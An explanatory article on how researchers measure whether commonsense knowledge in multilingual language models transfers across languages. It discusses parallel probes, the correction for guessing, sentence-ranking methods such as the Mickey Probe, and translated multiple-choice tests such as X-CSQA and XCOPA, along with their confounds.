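# Measuring whether commonsense knowledge transfers across languages in multilingual language models

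## Commonsense knowledge, transfer and parallel tests

A multilingual language model is trained on text in many languages. These models tend to do best in English, and since about 2020 researchers have been testing how much of the everyday knowledge behind the English answers is still available when the same question is asked in Hindi, Swahili or Amharic. They usually ask the model the same questions in each language and compare the scores. For the strongest models, the gap has closed in most languages but remains very large in a few. *Global PIQA* (2025), a set of everyday questions that more than 350 researchers wrote and translated by hand or corrected after machine translation, now includes results for models from early 2026. At least one model reaches 90% in all but six of the 131 language varieties that share the same questions. In Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, the best score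 is 33% on questions with four options.

Low scores are hard to interpret. *Uhura* (2024), a benchmark of science and truthfulness questions in six African languages, includes a question about what happens after someone dreams of finding success in the future. In three of the options, the dreamer succeeds in some form, but the correct answer is that nothing will happen. GPT-4 answered correctly in English and added that dreams don't cause future events. In Amharic, o1-preview chose the option that the dreamer will be successful. Because these are two different OpenAI models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. However, o1-preview scored well above GPT-4 on the Amharic truthfulness questions and about the same in English, so a weaker model is not the explanation.

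Suppose a single model had given both answers. The miss in Amharic could mean any of these things:

- The model lacks the knowledge, and its English answer was a lucky guess, which happens a quarter of the time with four options. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, is strict about this: it counts knowledge as missing only where 23 models, taken together, do no better than guessing in English and in the local language.
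- The model has the knowledge but cannot reach it from Amharic. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, describe knowledge stored in a form that is not accessible from other languages.
- The model misreads the question. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) reproduces the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on a Swahili physics problem, where the model tries "force" and then "current" as meanings of *miale*, the word for the flashes of light in the question. A dream can also be an ambition, and a model that took the word that way would have some reason to pick success.
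- The translation is bad. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found a school maths problem in which human translators had turned "every second glass" into German for "each additional glass", which changes the sum.
- The local norm is different. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Beyond English*, give the examples of what people drink in the morning and what time of day a wedding starts. *Uhura* puts the Amharic answer down to common superstition about dreams, which is close to this reading, but offers no test of it.

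Option order could also explain the result. The English and Amharic versions of the dream question list their options in different orders, and both models answered "D". A model biased toward the last option would have been right in English and wrong in Amharic without using any commonsense knowledge.

A model's answers may also vary more in one language than in another. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) gives the example of a question about the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti, to which the answer is 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers correctly in Hindi but is often wrong in Hebrew. A single Hebrew answer can't show whether the model lacks access to the fact in that language or has access but answers more noisily. Over repeated attempts, guesses made without access should fall anywhere between 1500 BC and 2024, while noisy answers should scatter around 1992.

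### Common sense and named facts

Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge of the physical world and human behaviour that people usually leave unsaid. It differs from facts about named people and places. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses mountains as an example. It is common sense that mountains are high, whereas the fact that Mount Fuji is 3,776 metres high is "referenced" knowledge, the kind a person looks up. Three annotators sorted benchmark questions into the two kinds for the paper. The features that best separated the two kinds were whether people pick the knowledge up through their own experience and whether it rests on shared belief rather than proof.

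The distinction between commonsense and referenced knowledge is blurry, and the benchmarks test both. In samples of 100 questions each, Do and colleagues judged 27% of CommonsenseQA (±9 points) and 56% of its successor (±10 points) to be about referenced knowledge. X-CSQA, one of the main multilingual tests, is a translation of CommonsenseQA and probably inherits much of this mixture. The mixture also affects scores, since three of the four models they tested did roughly 4 to 7 points worse on the commonsense questions than on the others.

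One reason ordinary knowledge is harder is that writers presuppose everyday facts and discuss unusual events at length. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) discusses this pattern, which is known as reporting bias. Bananas are the standard example. "Green banana" is far more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, and RoBERTa, a small English model from 2019, ranked green as the most likely colour of a banana.

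Larger models overcame this. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the colour of 198 objects that each have one typical colour. Picking the colour that most often appears beside the object's name in books gives 43.9% accuracy. The largest GPT-3 model reached 82.3% and Google's PaLM 80.8%, each after seeing five worked examples. So a model can learn a good deal of common sense from text even though few sentences state it outright. The test covered only colours, in English, but a model would probably learn the same colours from enough Hindi text.

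Transfer of commonsense knowledge is hard to study because the source language is hard to trace. To find out where a model learned the name of a small-town mayor, researchers can at least check which languages the name appears in. They have no such clue for the colour of bananas, so a correct answer in Hindi may depend entirely on English text or not at all.

Researchers disagree even about what a commonsense score measures. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly*, use commonsense questions to gauge a model's basic ability in a language. They reason that a model without common sense in a language could hardly write sensibly in it, and that such elementary facts are hard to learn by memorising sentences. To study knowledge, they use facts about cities and historical figures instead. On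 that view, a low Swahili score on commonsense questions is mainly evidence that the model's Swahili is poor.

### What a multilingual model learns from

XLM-R is an old model by now, but it features in many of the commonsense studies, and its makers at Facebook AI published how much text it saw in each language. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained it on a hundred languages. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it gets a stretch of text in one language with some tokens hidden, assigns a probability to every token that could fill each gap, and has its internal numbers adjusted so that the token actually hidden there becomes more probable. (Chat models such as GPT-4 predict the next token instead of a hidden one.)

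XLM-R is trained without pairs of translated sentences or language labels. All hundred languages share one vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and one set of parameters. If something learned from English text helps in Swahili, it must be because the two languages share these.

The supply of text varies greatly between languages. A model's pretraining corpus is the text it learns from before any tuning for a task. XLM-R's contains about 301 GB of English, which is 15 times as much as Hindi (20 GB) and nearly 190 times as much as Swahili (1.6 GB). Counted in tokens, it has 32 times as much English as Hindi, partly because Hindi's script takes more bytes per letter. On the web itself, English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, according to Daniel Gerszon Mahler in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). Conneau and colleagues reduced the imbalance in the corpus by using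 one snapshot of the web for English and twelve for every other language.

Training also sampled the smaller languages more often than their share of the text. Roughly, each language's sampling rate was proportional to its share raised to the power 0.3. If corpus size stands in for the number of sentences, English then comes up about five times as often as Swahili instead of 190 times. The model therefore sees each Swahili sentence about forty times as often as each English one, but this repetition does not add any everyday situations missing from the 1.6 GB of Swahili text.

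### Equal scores, equal answers and transfer

Gao and colleagues distinguish three claims that people may mean when they say knowledge "transfers" between languages. The weakest is that the model is equally accurate in two languages. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the model answers the same questions correctly in both. A model that scores 60% in both English and Hindi could be right in both languages on as few as 20% of the questions.

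A stronger claim is that the model has cross-lingual consistency, meaning that it gives the same answers in both languages, whether right or wrong. Consistent answers can come from transfer, but they can also come from learning the same fact separately in each language. For example, a model could learn that glass breaks from English books and learn it again from Hindi books.

Cross-lingual transfer, in the strict sense, means that a model learns something in one language and uses it in another. To show it, a researcher has to know that the model learned the information in only one language. Gao and colleagues ensured this by inventing places, such as a town called Tempest Hollow, and teaching models only in English which continent some of these places were on. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model whose additional training gave it no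 exposure to certain entities in Persian, and then tests it in Persian on what it had learned about them in English. The transfer score was 39.9%, so some of the knowledge transferred but most did not. Both experiments concern facts about entities, however. Lasik and colleagues, who taught models the birth dates and home towns of fictional Poles, warn that their results may not extend to common sense.

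The literature also uses "transfer" more loosely, to describe tuning a model on English questions and then testing it on the same kind of question in other languages, as Lin and colleagues do with X-CSQA. A skill can carry over in such a test, even if it is only the skill of picking one option out of five, but a good score in the other language doesn't show where the model learned the everyday facts. The same caution applies to the *transfer gap*, which is accuracy in the source language (nearly always English) minus accuracy in the target language. Despite its name, the gap does not isolate transfer, because every explanation listed for the Amharic miss can contribute to it.

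### Parallel probes and the correction for guessing

A parallel probe is a test item that exists in several languages with the same meaning and the same correct answer. In the Mickey Probe, a test by Lin and colleagues, a model has to rank a true sentence above four false ones. Their formal condition is that, for every item, each option *i* must mean the same in every language. This includes the false options (distractors). One item in the collection of Gao and colleagues says that something came packed in bubble wrap and asks for the cause, with "it was fragile" and "it was small" as the choices. If a translator made "small" sound like "delicate", "it was fragile" would still be the correct answer, but the question would be harder.

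Some items cannot meet the condition, however good the translator is. One question in *Global PIQA* depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. The researchers dropped that question and five others from every language. They dropped two more from the Ekpeye version because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west.

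Scores on such items also need a zero point. The chance level is the accuracy that guessing would reach: 50% with two options, 25% with four, 20% with five. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With chance level *c*, its accuracy *A* will be *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

*k* = (*A* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

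Corrected for chance, an accuracy of 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2 on a test with two options and (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5 on a test with five. The correction can also change how large a gap between languages appears. On X-CSQA, which has five options, the larger version of XLM-R scored 66.7% in English and 41.6% in Swahili. The raw Swahili score is 62% of the English one. After the correction, the scores are 0.58 in English and 0.27 in Swahili, so the Swahili score is less than half the English one.

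The formula assumes that a model either identifies the correct answer or guesses at random among all the options, but a model can also have partial knowledge. One that always rules out three wrong options out of five and picks at random between the other two gets 50% and a corrected score of 0.375, though it never identifies the correct answer. Plausible wrong options can also push accuracy below chance, which makes the score negative. Gao and colleagues use a variant that sets negative values to zero and divides by how far ChatGPT's English accuracy exceeds chance. A score of 1 then means accuracy equal to ChatGPT's in English rather than perfect accuracy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

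The correction doesn't help with small samples either. The 33% in Ekpeye comes from 101 questions, and random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twenty. Since it is also the best result among many models, it may well be no better than guessing.

Even a flawless parallel probe does not remove confounds, which are factors that vary along with the one under study and could produce the same result. Swahili differs from English in how much text XLM-R was trained on, in its grammar, in how its words split into tokens, and in how well the available tools translate into it. A low Swahili score could result from any of these differences or from missing knowledge.

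Study designs differ in which of these they can rule out. Ranking true and false sentences needs no training on the task, so practice in English can't skew the result. Translated multiple-choice tests are closer to how people use models, but they require tuning or prompting. Both kinds of test depend on the translation and the scoring, which other studies check directly. Questions written by native speakers avoid translation and can cover local customs, but they are no longer the same questions in every language. Comparing a model's answers item by item shows whether it makes different mistakes in languages where its scores are equal, while studies across dozens of languages look for what the low-scoring languages have in common, such as a small corpus. To show that a model learned something in one language and can use it in another, researchers have to control the text it is trained on.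 The experiments with Tempest Hollow, the fictional Poles and the Persian questions all did so with named entities, which are much easier to keep out of a corpus than everyday knowledge such as the colour of a banana.

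## Ranking true and false sentences without any training

Researchers can test a language model's knowledge of the world without first training it to answer questions. They give it a sentence and measure the probabilities it assigns to the words. Unlike tests on the translated multiple-choice sets X-CSQA and X-CODAH, this method needs no tuning on English questions, but it has other problems.

### Filling in a blank

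The best-known early test of this kind is LAMA, from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). It consists of facts written as English sentences with one word missing. Most of the facts concern named people and places, but 11,458 come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between concepts. For each of these, the researchers found a matching sentence in Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), an English collection of everyday statements, and blanked out the word that completes the fact. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank and gets a point if the expected word comes first. BERT-large, the best of the English models tested, got 19.2% of the commonsense items right.

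That figure probably understates what BERT-large had learned. For "Birds have ___", where the expected answer is "feathers", BERT-large gave "wings" a probability of about 17% and "feathers" about 4%, just behind "nests". For "A pond is for ___", it ranked "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing" above the expected "fish". Petroni and colleagues discard any rival answer that the database also lists as correct, but this only helps where the database is complete. They describe their scores as a lower bound because the same model sometimes gives a better answer when the sentence is worded differently.

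A model also splits probability among different ways of writing the same answer, which is usually called *surface form competition*. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "PARIS", which split the probability for a single city. A wrong answer with only one spelling can then get the highest probability.

These flaws lower every model's score in English, but they distort comparisons between languages more because they differ from one language to the next. LAMA accepts only single-token answers, and the same name can be one token in one language and two in another. The multilingual model mBERT has "Hamburg" in its vocabulary but splits the French "Hambourg" into "Ham" and "bourg". Lin and colleagues point out that such splits are very common in Chinese, so a single-token rule would leave each language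 with a different set of facts. A longer list of candidates also makes the test harder. Petroni and colleagues therefore had all their English models choose from the same 21,000 words, but English and Hindi have no such list in common.

Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) extended the test to 53 languages in *Multilingual LAMA* and called the result mLAMA. They left out common sense because they saw no way to get comparable items from a crowd-sourced database like ConceptNet, whereas names of people and places are easy to look up in many languages in Wikidata. Even with names, they found translations for only 43% of the facts in the average language, so they compared each language with English on the facts the two shared. In 32 of the 53 languages, mBERT scored less than 60% of its English result.

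Kassner and colleagues' most useful finding for later work is that the blank itself can cause errors. A French sentence about a country needs *à* before Cyprus, *au* before Mexico and *en* before India, so a single template with a fixed preposition makes some correct answers ungrammatical. mBERT also sometimes filled "was born in ___" with a year when the correct answer was a city. They dealt with both problems by making the model choose from a closed list of the right type, such as cities. They also allowed answers of several tokens, scoring each by the average log-probability of its tokens. For these longer answers, accuracy averaged 3% across languages with a free choice of words and 17% with the closed list. The same model produced both results, so some of the failures under free choice were not due to missing knowledge.

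A closed list doesn't remove every bias. When Kassner and colleagues asked mBERT where various things had been created, its most frequent answer was Italy in Italian, Germany in German, the Netherlands in Dutch and Japan in English, although the facts were the same in every language. The usual correction for guessing doesn't account for this bias, because it assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options. Taking the answer that most languages agreed on raised accuracy from 35.0% (English alone) to 41.1%, presumably in part because the national biases cancelled out.

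### Five sentences, one of them true

Lin and colleagues' Mickey Probe applies the idea of a closed list to whole sentences that test common sense. Each item has five statements, and the model must score the true one highest. The project page, USC INK Lab's *MickeyProbe*, gives a full example. The true sentence is "You can use a credit card wallet to carry all your credit cards." Three of the false ones change only a verb, so that you "load" or "plug" the wallet, or use it to "log" the cards. In the fourth, you "plan a coin cap wallet."

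Because the model scores complete sentences, it doesn't matter how many tokens a word takes up or whether two languages share a vocabulary. A sentence can also have more than one correct completion, as in "birds have wings" and "birds have feathers", as long as the options meant to be false are actually false.

The comparison between languages rests on the formal condition that each option means the same in every language. Write *M*(*i*, *l*) for sentence *i* of an item in language *l*. If sentence *t* is the true one, a perfect model satisfies

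P(*M*(*i*, *l*)) ≤ P(*M*(*t*, *l*))

for every option *i* in every language *l*. Real models fall short of this, and the measure of how far is hit@1 accuracy: the share of items in which the true sentence gets the top score.

The dataset has about 10,200 items in 11 languages, for a total of 561,000 sentences. The languages are English, Spanish, Dutch, German, French, Italian, Russian, Bulgarian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Hindi. None is as low-resource as Amharic, let alone Ekpeye.

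### Scoring a sentence with a model that fills gaps

Models such as mBERT and XLM-R learn by filling gaps, and they have no built-in way to give the probability of a whole sentence. Lin and colleagues used a substitute from Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*. For a sentence *W* with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, hide each token in turn, ask the model how probable the hidden token is given all the others, and add up the logarithms:

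PLL(*W*) = Σₜ log P(*w*ₜ | all the other tokens of *W*)

This is the pseudo-log-likelihood. Take "Glass breaks easily", ignore the full stop, and count each word as one token. With invented probabilities, the sum might go like this:

| Hidden word | Probability in "Glass breaks easily" | Log | Probability in "Glass sings easily" | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
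| second | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| third | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Sum (PLL) | | −3.73 | | −13.82 |

The model picks the sentence whose score is closer to zero, which here would be the true one. The odd verb lowers the score at its own position and also makes the words on either side harder to predict.

A pseudo-log-likelihood measures how well the words of a sentence fit together and largely excludes how rare the whole phrase is, so it differs from the logarithm of the sentence's probability. Salazar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the name "San Francisco". GPT-2, which predicts words from left to right, gives "San" a log-probability of −7.749, because almost any word could have come first. "Francisco" is then easy to predict, at −0.944, for a total of −8.693. RoBERTa predicts each word from the other, so the log-probabilities are only −0.006 for "San" and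 −1.000 for "Francisco", for a total of −1.006. A measure that largely excludes rarity seems close to what a commonsense test needs, since many true statements are rare.

Salazar and colleagues had tried the score on grammar first. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which one is acceptable and the other is not, the smaller BERT model picked the acceptable sentence 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for GPT-2 and 88.6% for people. Every extra token adds another negative number to the score, so longer sentences tend to score worse unless researchers adjust for length. Length doesn't matter much in such pairs because the two sentences usually differ by a single word.

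### How Lin and colleagues built the items

1. They took true English sentences from OMCS, the collection that LAMA had also drawn on.
2. To make each false sentence, they replaced one to three words. They had a language model rank its guesses for the position and used a word from about the 200th to the 300th place. Guesses near the top would often have been true as well ("wings" for "feathers"), while words from far down the list would tend to produce gibberish.
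3. They translated all five sentences into the other ten languages with MarianMT, a set of open machine-translation models.
4. They translated the results back into English and compared them with the originals, using SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They kept translations with a similarity of at least 0.75.

This recipe is cheap and needs no native speakers, which is how the corpus got so large. However, it relies on the filter in step 4 to ensure that translations keep the same meaning. The true sentence and its false partners often differ by only one word out of a dozen, so SentenceBERT would probably give even those a high similarity score. A translation could therefore change the one word that matters and still pass the filter.

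The Chinese version of the wallet item suggests this happened. "Log all your credit cards" became a sentence about logging in to your credit cards. "Plug" became "insert", which is more natural with a wallet. The translator also dropped "all" from the true sentence and the one about logging in, but kept it in the other three.

### The scores of 2021

XLM-R Large, the bigger version of XLM-R, did very well in English and much worse elsewhere:

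| Language | hit@1 accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90.0% | 0.875 |
| German | 62.0% | 0.525 |
| Russian | 50.0% | 0.375 |
| Hindi | 44.0% | 0.300 |

With about 10,200 items per language, the sampling margin of error is around one percentage point, so these differences are too large to be sampling noise. However, they come from older models, so the Hindi figure is not an estimate of what a current model knows.

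The easiest languages differed across the models that Lin and colleagues compared. All the models were tested on the same sentences, so if bad translations alone had made some languages hard, roughly the same languages should have been hard for every model. Differences between the models must matter too, perhaps in their training text or the way they split words. Lin and colleagues concluded that neither corpus size nor translation quality was a major factor, but supporting that claim requires a comparison across more than these eleven languages.

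They also checked whether a preference for short sentences could explain the scores. Always choosing the shortest of the five sentences gets 35.8% in French, and they judged the influence of length to be small. Length can't explain a score like 90.0%, but 35.8% is well above the 20% expected from guessing. A model with no commonsense knowledge in French could beat 20% just by ranking shorter sentences higher, so the baseline for French is arguably nearer 36% than 20%.

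Translation may explain why true sentences tend to be short. Replacing words one for one leaves an English sentence about the same length, but translation systems may render a natural sentence compactly and an odd one clumsily, word by word. In the Chinese wallet item, no false sentence is shorter than the true one.

### Does the recipe favour English?

Probably, though by how much is unknown. The following reasons are inferences from the way Lin and colleagues made the items, not measured effects.

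The false words were chosen for the test because an English model ranked them low. XLM-R learned English from web text by the same kind of gap-filling, so it is likely to rank many of the same words low, which lowers the pseudo-log-likelihood of the false sentences. A high English score therefore partly reflects how similarly the two models rank English words. In the Hindi version, a translation system chose the word for "plug", and nothing in the procedure ensures that a Hindi model would rank it low.

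To test this, one could reverse the procedure by starting from true Hindi sentences, having a Hindi model supply the 200th to 300th guesses, and translating the items into English. If XLM-R's lead in English shrank a lot, the original procedure would have caused much of the original gap.

The number of tokens per word may add to the bias. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that the pseudo-log-likelihood inflates the scores of words that consist of several tokens. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When the model has to predict "so", the other two pieces stay visible and make it easy to guess, so a surprising word can get a good score. They fix this by hiding the later pieces of the word along with the piece being scored. On BLiMP, this raised the smaller RoBERTa model's accuracy from 85.4% to 86.7%.

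That is a small change, but the problem could be larger in the Mickey Probe's other languages. A model fills a single gap with one token, so the false English words tend to be ones that tokenisers leave whole. Their translations into Hindi or Russian may well be split into several tokens. If the false word is split more often than the true one, the false sentence's score is inflated, a bias largely absent in English. Kauf and Ivanova tested only English and warn that their results might not carry over to languages with many tokens per word.

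Spacing before punctuation could also help XLM-R identify the true sentences. In the printed English item, each of the four false sentences has a space before its full stop and the true one doesn't. XLM-R's tokeniser keeps that space, while mBERT's discards it. If the pattern runs through the whole English file and the scoring used the text as printed, XLM-R could pick out many true sentences by the missing space. The Chinese version also has stray spaces, but in different places, and one of its false sentences has none. One item isn't enough to tell how common the pattern is, but anyone with the corpus could quickly check by counting the spaces.

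Some features of the recipe favor other languages over English. The length cue makes the French items easier, and awkward translations of false sentences probably make items easier in other languages too. The overall bias toward English may therefore not be large. Still, the gap between 90.0% in English and 44.0% in Hindi is not a reliable measure of how much common sense XLM-R had in English but lacked in Hindi.

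### Ranking with today's models

Most current models read from left to right, which makes the scoring simpler. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given only the tokens before it:

log P(*W*) = Σₜ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

The model computes this sum in one pass over the sentence, whereas the pseudo-log-likelihood takes a separate pass for every token. *BEAR* (2024), a successor to LAMA for facts about entities, replaces the blank with a set of complete statements and ranks them by this sum, or by the pseudo-log-likelihood if the model is a gap-filler. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses the same two formulas. It is therefore technically possible to rerun the Mickey Probe on a recent model with downloadable weights. The strongest closed models generally can't be tested this way, because their makers don't let users see the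 probability the model assigns to a text they supply.

Nobody seems to have published such a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026, but the method is still used to test grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) ranks 12,866 pairs of sentences in 33 languages, testing words such as "any" and "ever" that fit only certain contexts. Gemma-3-27B did best of the recent multilingual models it covers. The 8B and 14B versions of Llama and Qwen did no better than tiny models trained on 100 MB of text in a single language. A model that struggles with a language's grammar may also do badly on commonsense tests in that language, for reasons unrelated to its commonsense knowledge.

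The later dataset most similar to the Mickey Probe is *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a set of sentence pairs that covers 17 languages besides English and builds on an English set called COMPS. COMPS contains 49,340 pairs, such as "a beaver has a flat tail" and "a gorilla has a flat tail", about 521 everyday concepts, according to *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024). The false sentences come from lists of which things have which properties, so no English model selected them for being improbable. GPT-4o did much of the translating, with German and Chinese versions alongside the English to settle ambiguities (a "bat" could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment). Speakers of each language corrected the concepts and properties before GPT-4o joined them into sentences.

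He and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It still did relatively well in English and much worse in languages with less training text, with especially large drops in Hungarian and Catalan. The false sentences in this test have a different origin from the Mickey Probe's, so distractors made in English can't fully explain why models do better in English on tests like these. The type of false sentence made a large difference in XCOMPS as well. The model easily ranked a toaster above a wren as something for heating food, but did worse when the alternative was a coffee maker, a fridge or a kettle.

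The two sentences in an XCOMPS pair have different subjects, and a left-to-right model gives a lower probability to a sentence that opens with an unusual word, as GPT-2 did with "San". If "refrigerator" is a more common word than "toaster" in some language, the false sentence gets an advantage unrelated to heating food. The Mickey Probe has less of this problem because its five sentences often open with the same words, which affect each sentence's score equally. Some of the sample sentences in XCOMPS also contain grammatical errors. The Hungarian one lacks the ending that marks "toaster" as the object of "use", and the Spanish one lacks its article. Both sentences of a pair share the mistake, so it doesn't favour either, but it may make the ranking less reliable in Hungarian, one of the languages with the largest drops.

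A deeper worry about every ranking test is that a sentence's probability is not the same as its truth. One reason is reporting bias. As *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out, "a person dying" is more likely to appear in text than "a person breathing".

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested how far this can mislead. They had 35 left-to-right models, none tuned for chat, rank pairs of sentences that differ in one word, in both English and Mandarin. A typical English set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The models usually ranked "doctor" above "stamp". They did worse when the alternative was "medication", which can't discover anything either but is more closely related to cures. The same happened in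 Mandarin.

In the hardest pairs, one sentence describes an unlikely but possible event, and the other describes an impossible event using closely related words. For example, an explorer could give a car a parking ticket but a brake could not, even though "brake" is associated with cars. On these pairs, word association outweighed any knowledge the models had of which events are possible. Every model performed at or below chance, and the smaller models often beat the larger ones.

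The 90.0% may partly reflect word association rather than commonsense knowledge. A word ranked 200th or lower on an English model's list will often have little to do with the rest of the sentence, so a model can reject it by association alone. The Mickey Probe contains few pairs that would distinguish knowledge from association, except by accident. Such pairs may be more common after translation, as when the absurd "plug" a wallet becomes "insert" a wallet.

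Some newer work asks models to write sentences instead of ranking them. Martínez-Murillo, Lloret and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?*, gave models three words and asked for a sensible sentence containing them, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Valencian. The models again did best in English and significantly worse in the less-resourced languages. They couldn't succeed at this task merely by spotting an odd word, but they also had to write well in Valencian, and a clumsy sentence can lose marks even if its idea is sound. The graders included human annotators and two language models, whose own grasp of Valencian affects the scores.

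## Translated multiple-choice tests

Since 2020, researchers have also translated several English multiple-choice tests of common sense and compared how many questions a model gets right in each language.

### Making the tests

*XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) translates COPA, an English test of causes and effects. Each item describes a situation, and the model has to pick the more plausible of two causes or two results. In one item, a girl found a bug in her cereal, and the two possible results are that she poured milk in the bowl or that she lost her appetite. XCOPA has 500 test questions in each of 11 languages, which the researchers chose to be as varied as possible: Estonian, Haitian Creole, Indonesian, Italian, Mandarin, Eastern Apurímac Quechua, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese.

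A single paid translator handled each language, because cheaper crowd work had gone badly in a trial. The translators answered each English question before translating it. On average they disagreed with the majority answer on 2.4% of the test questions, and the Quechua translator did so on 5.2%. Most of the disputed items the researchers looked at were ambiguous, such as whether a detective who reveals an anomaly in a case then finalises his theory or scraps it. Disputed answers are therefore too rare to explain a gap of ten or twenty points between languages.

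XWinograd, from *It's All in the Heads* (2021), covers English, French, Japanese, Russian, Chinese and Portuguese. Its items are Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In the classic English example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the model has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. Such items are awkward to translate because grammatical gender can reveal the answer. In French, the word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine, so the pronoun in a literal translation would show which one is meant, and a translator has to find other nouns.

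XStoryCloze, from *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), consists of four-sentence stories, each with two possible endings. It exists in English and ten other languages, including Basque, Burmese, Swahili and Telugu.

Lin and colleagues used machine translation for their two tests after estimating that human translators would cost around $10,000. X-CSQA has 1,074 test questions with five options each, and X-CODAH has 1,000 scenes with four possible continuations each. Both are available in English and 15 other languages. The researchers used DeepL for ten of the 15 and Google for Arabic, Hindi, Swahili, Urdu and Vietnamese.

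Some multiple-choice questions become unanswerable when translated. In *mCSQA*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) give the example of an English question about how we make a cake, with the options roast, broil, grill, toast and bake. All five translate to the same Japanese verb, *yaku*.

### Tuning in English and testing in other languages

XLM-R learned only to fill gaps, so researchers usually tuned it on English questions before testing it. They join the question to each option in turn, and the model converts each pair into a list of numbers. A small added network turns each list into a single score *s*, and the scores become probabilities:

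P(option *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Tuning adjusts both the small network and XLM-R so that the correct option becomes more probable. Lin and colleagues tuned the model only on English questions, 8,888 for X-CSQA and 8,476 for X-CODAH, and then tested it in all 16 languages.

These are the results for XLM-R Large, with the scores corrected for guessing in brackets:

| Language | X-CSQA | X-CODAH |
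|---|---|---|
| English | 66.7% (0.58) | 66.4% (0.55) |
| French | 60.3% (0.50) | 60.1% (0.47) |
| Chinese | 52.7% (0.41) | 57.3% (0.43) |
| Hindi | 48.7% (0.36) | 49.1% (0.32) |
| Urdu | 45.2% (0.32) | 46.6% (0.29) |
| Swahili | 41.6% (0.27) | 42.2% (0.23) |

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate a problem that newer tests share. Swahili, Urdu, Hindi and Arabic have the lowest scores on both tests. They are also the four languages with the least text in XLM-R's pretraining corpus, and the tests were translated into all four with Google instead of DeepL. The scores alone can't show how much of the drop comes from scarce training text and how much from worse translations.

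Training one model on a hundred languages also lowers its accuracy in English. RoBERTa Large, an English-only model, scored 81.6% on the English version of X-CODAH, 15 points above XLM-R Large.

### The skill and the knowledge

If XLM-R scores well in Swahili after fine-tuning on English questions, that shows its ability to compare answer options transferred. It doesn't show where the model learned the everyday facts, which could have come from its 1.6 GB of Swahili text, from English web text, or from the English fine-tuning questions.

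A low score is just as hard to interpret, because it can depend on which English questions the model was tuned on. When Ponti and colleagues tuned XLM-R Large on COPA's own 400 English training questions, it averaged 52.4% across the 11 languages of XCOPA, where guessing gets 50%. When they tuned it instead on Social IQa, a set of 33,000 English questions about how people behave towards each other, it averaged 68.4%. On a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect score is 1, the average rose from 0.05 to 0.37.

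The larger set may have taught the model some everyday facts, but questions about social situations seem unlikely to have supplied most of what it needed to know about things like red, puffy eyes. It seems more likely that XLM-R Large had much of the knowledge from the start and that 400 examples were too few to teach such a large model how to use it in this format. The smaller XLM-R scored 55.6% after training on the same 400 examples. Someone who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that XLM-R Large had almost no common sense outside English.

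Ponti and colleagues also tested XLM-R Large with the situation hidden, so that it saw little more than the two options. It still scored 63.0% in English and 63.2% in Mandarin, but 56.0% in Swahili. Guessing would almost never reach 63% on 500 questions, although the researchers describe these results as not much better than chance. The model must be getting some answers right because one option sounds more likely on its own, and this helps it less in Swahili.

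In another version, they hid only whether the question asked for a cause or a result. The model's score fell by nearly eight points in Mandarin but did not fall in Italian (72.8%, against 72.6% with everything visible). So the Italian score, at least, is weak evidence of causal reasoning, since the model may mostly be choosing whichever option fits the situation better.

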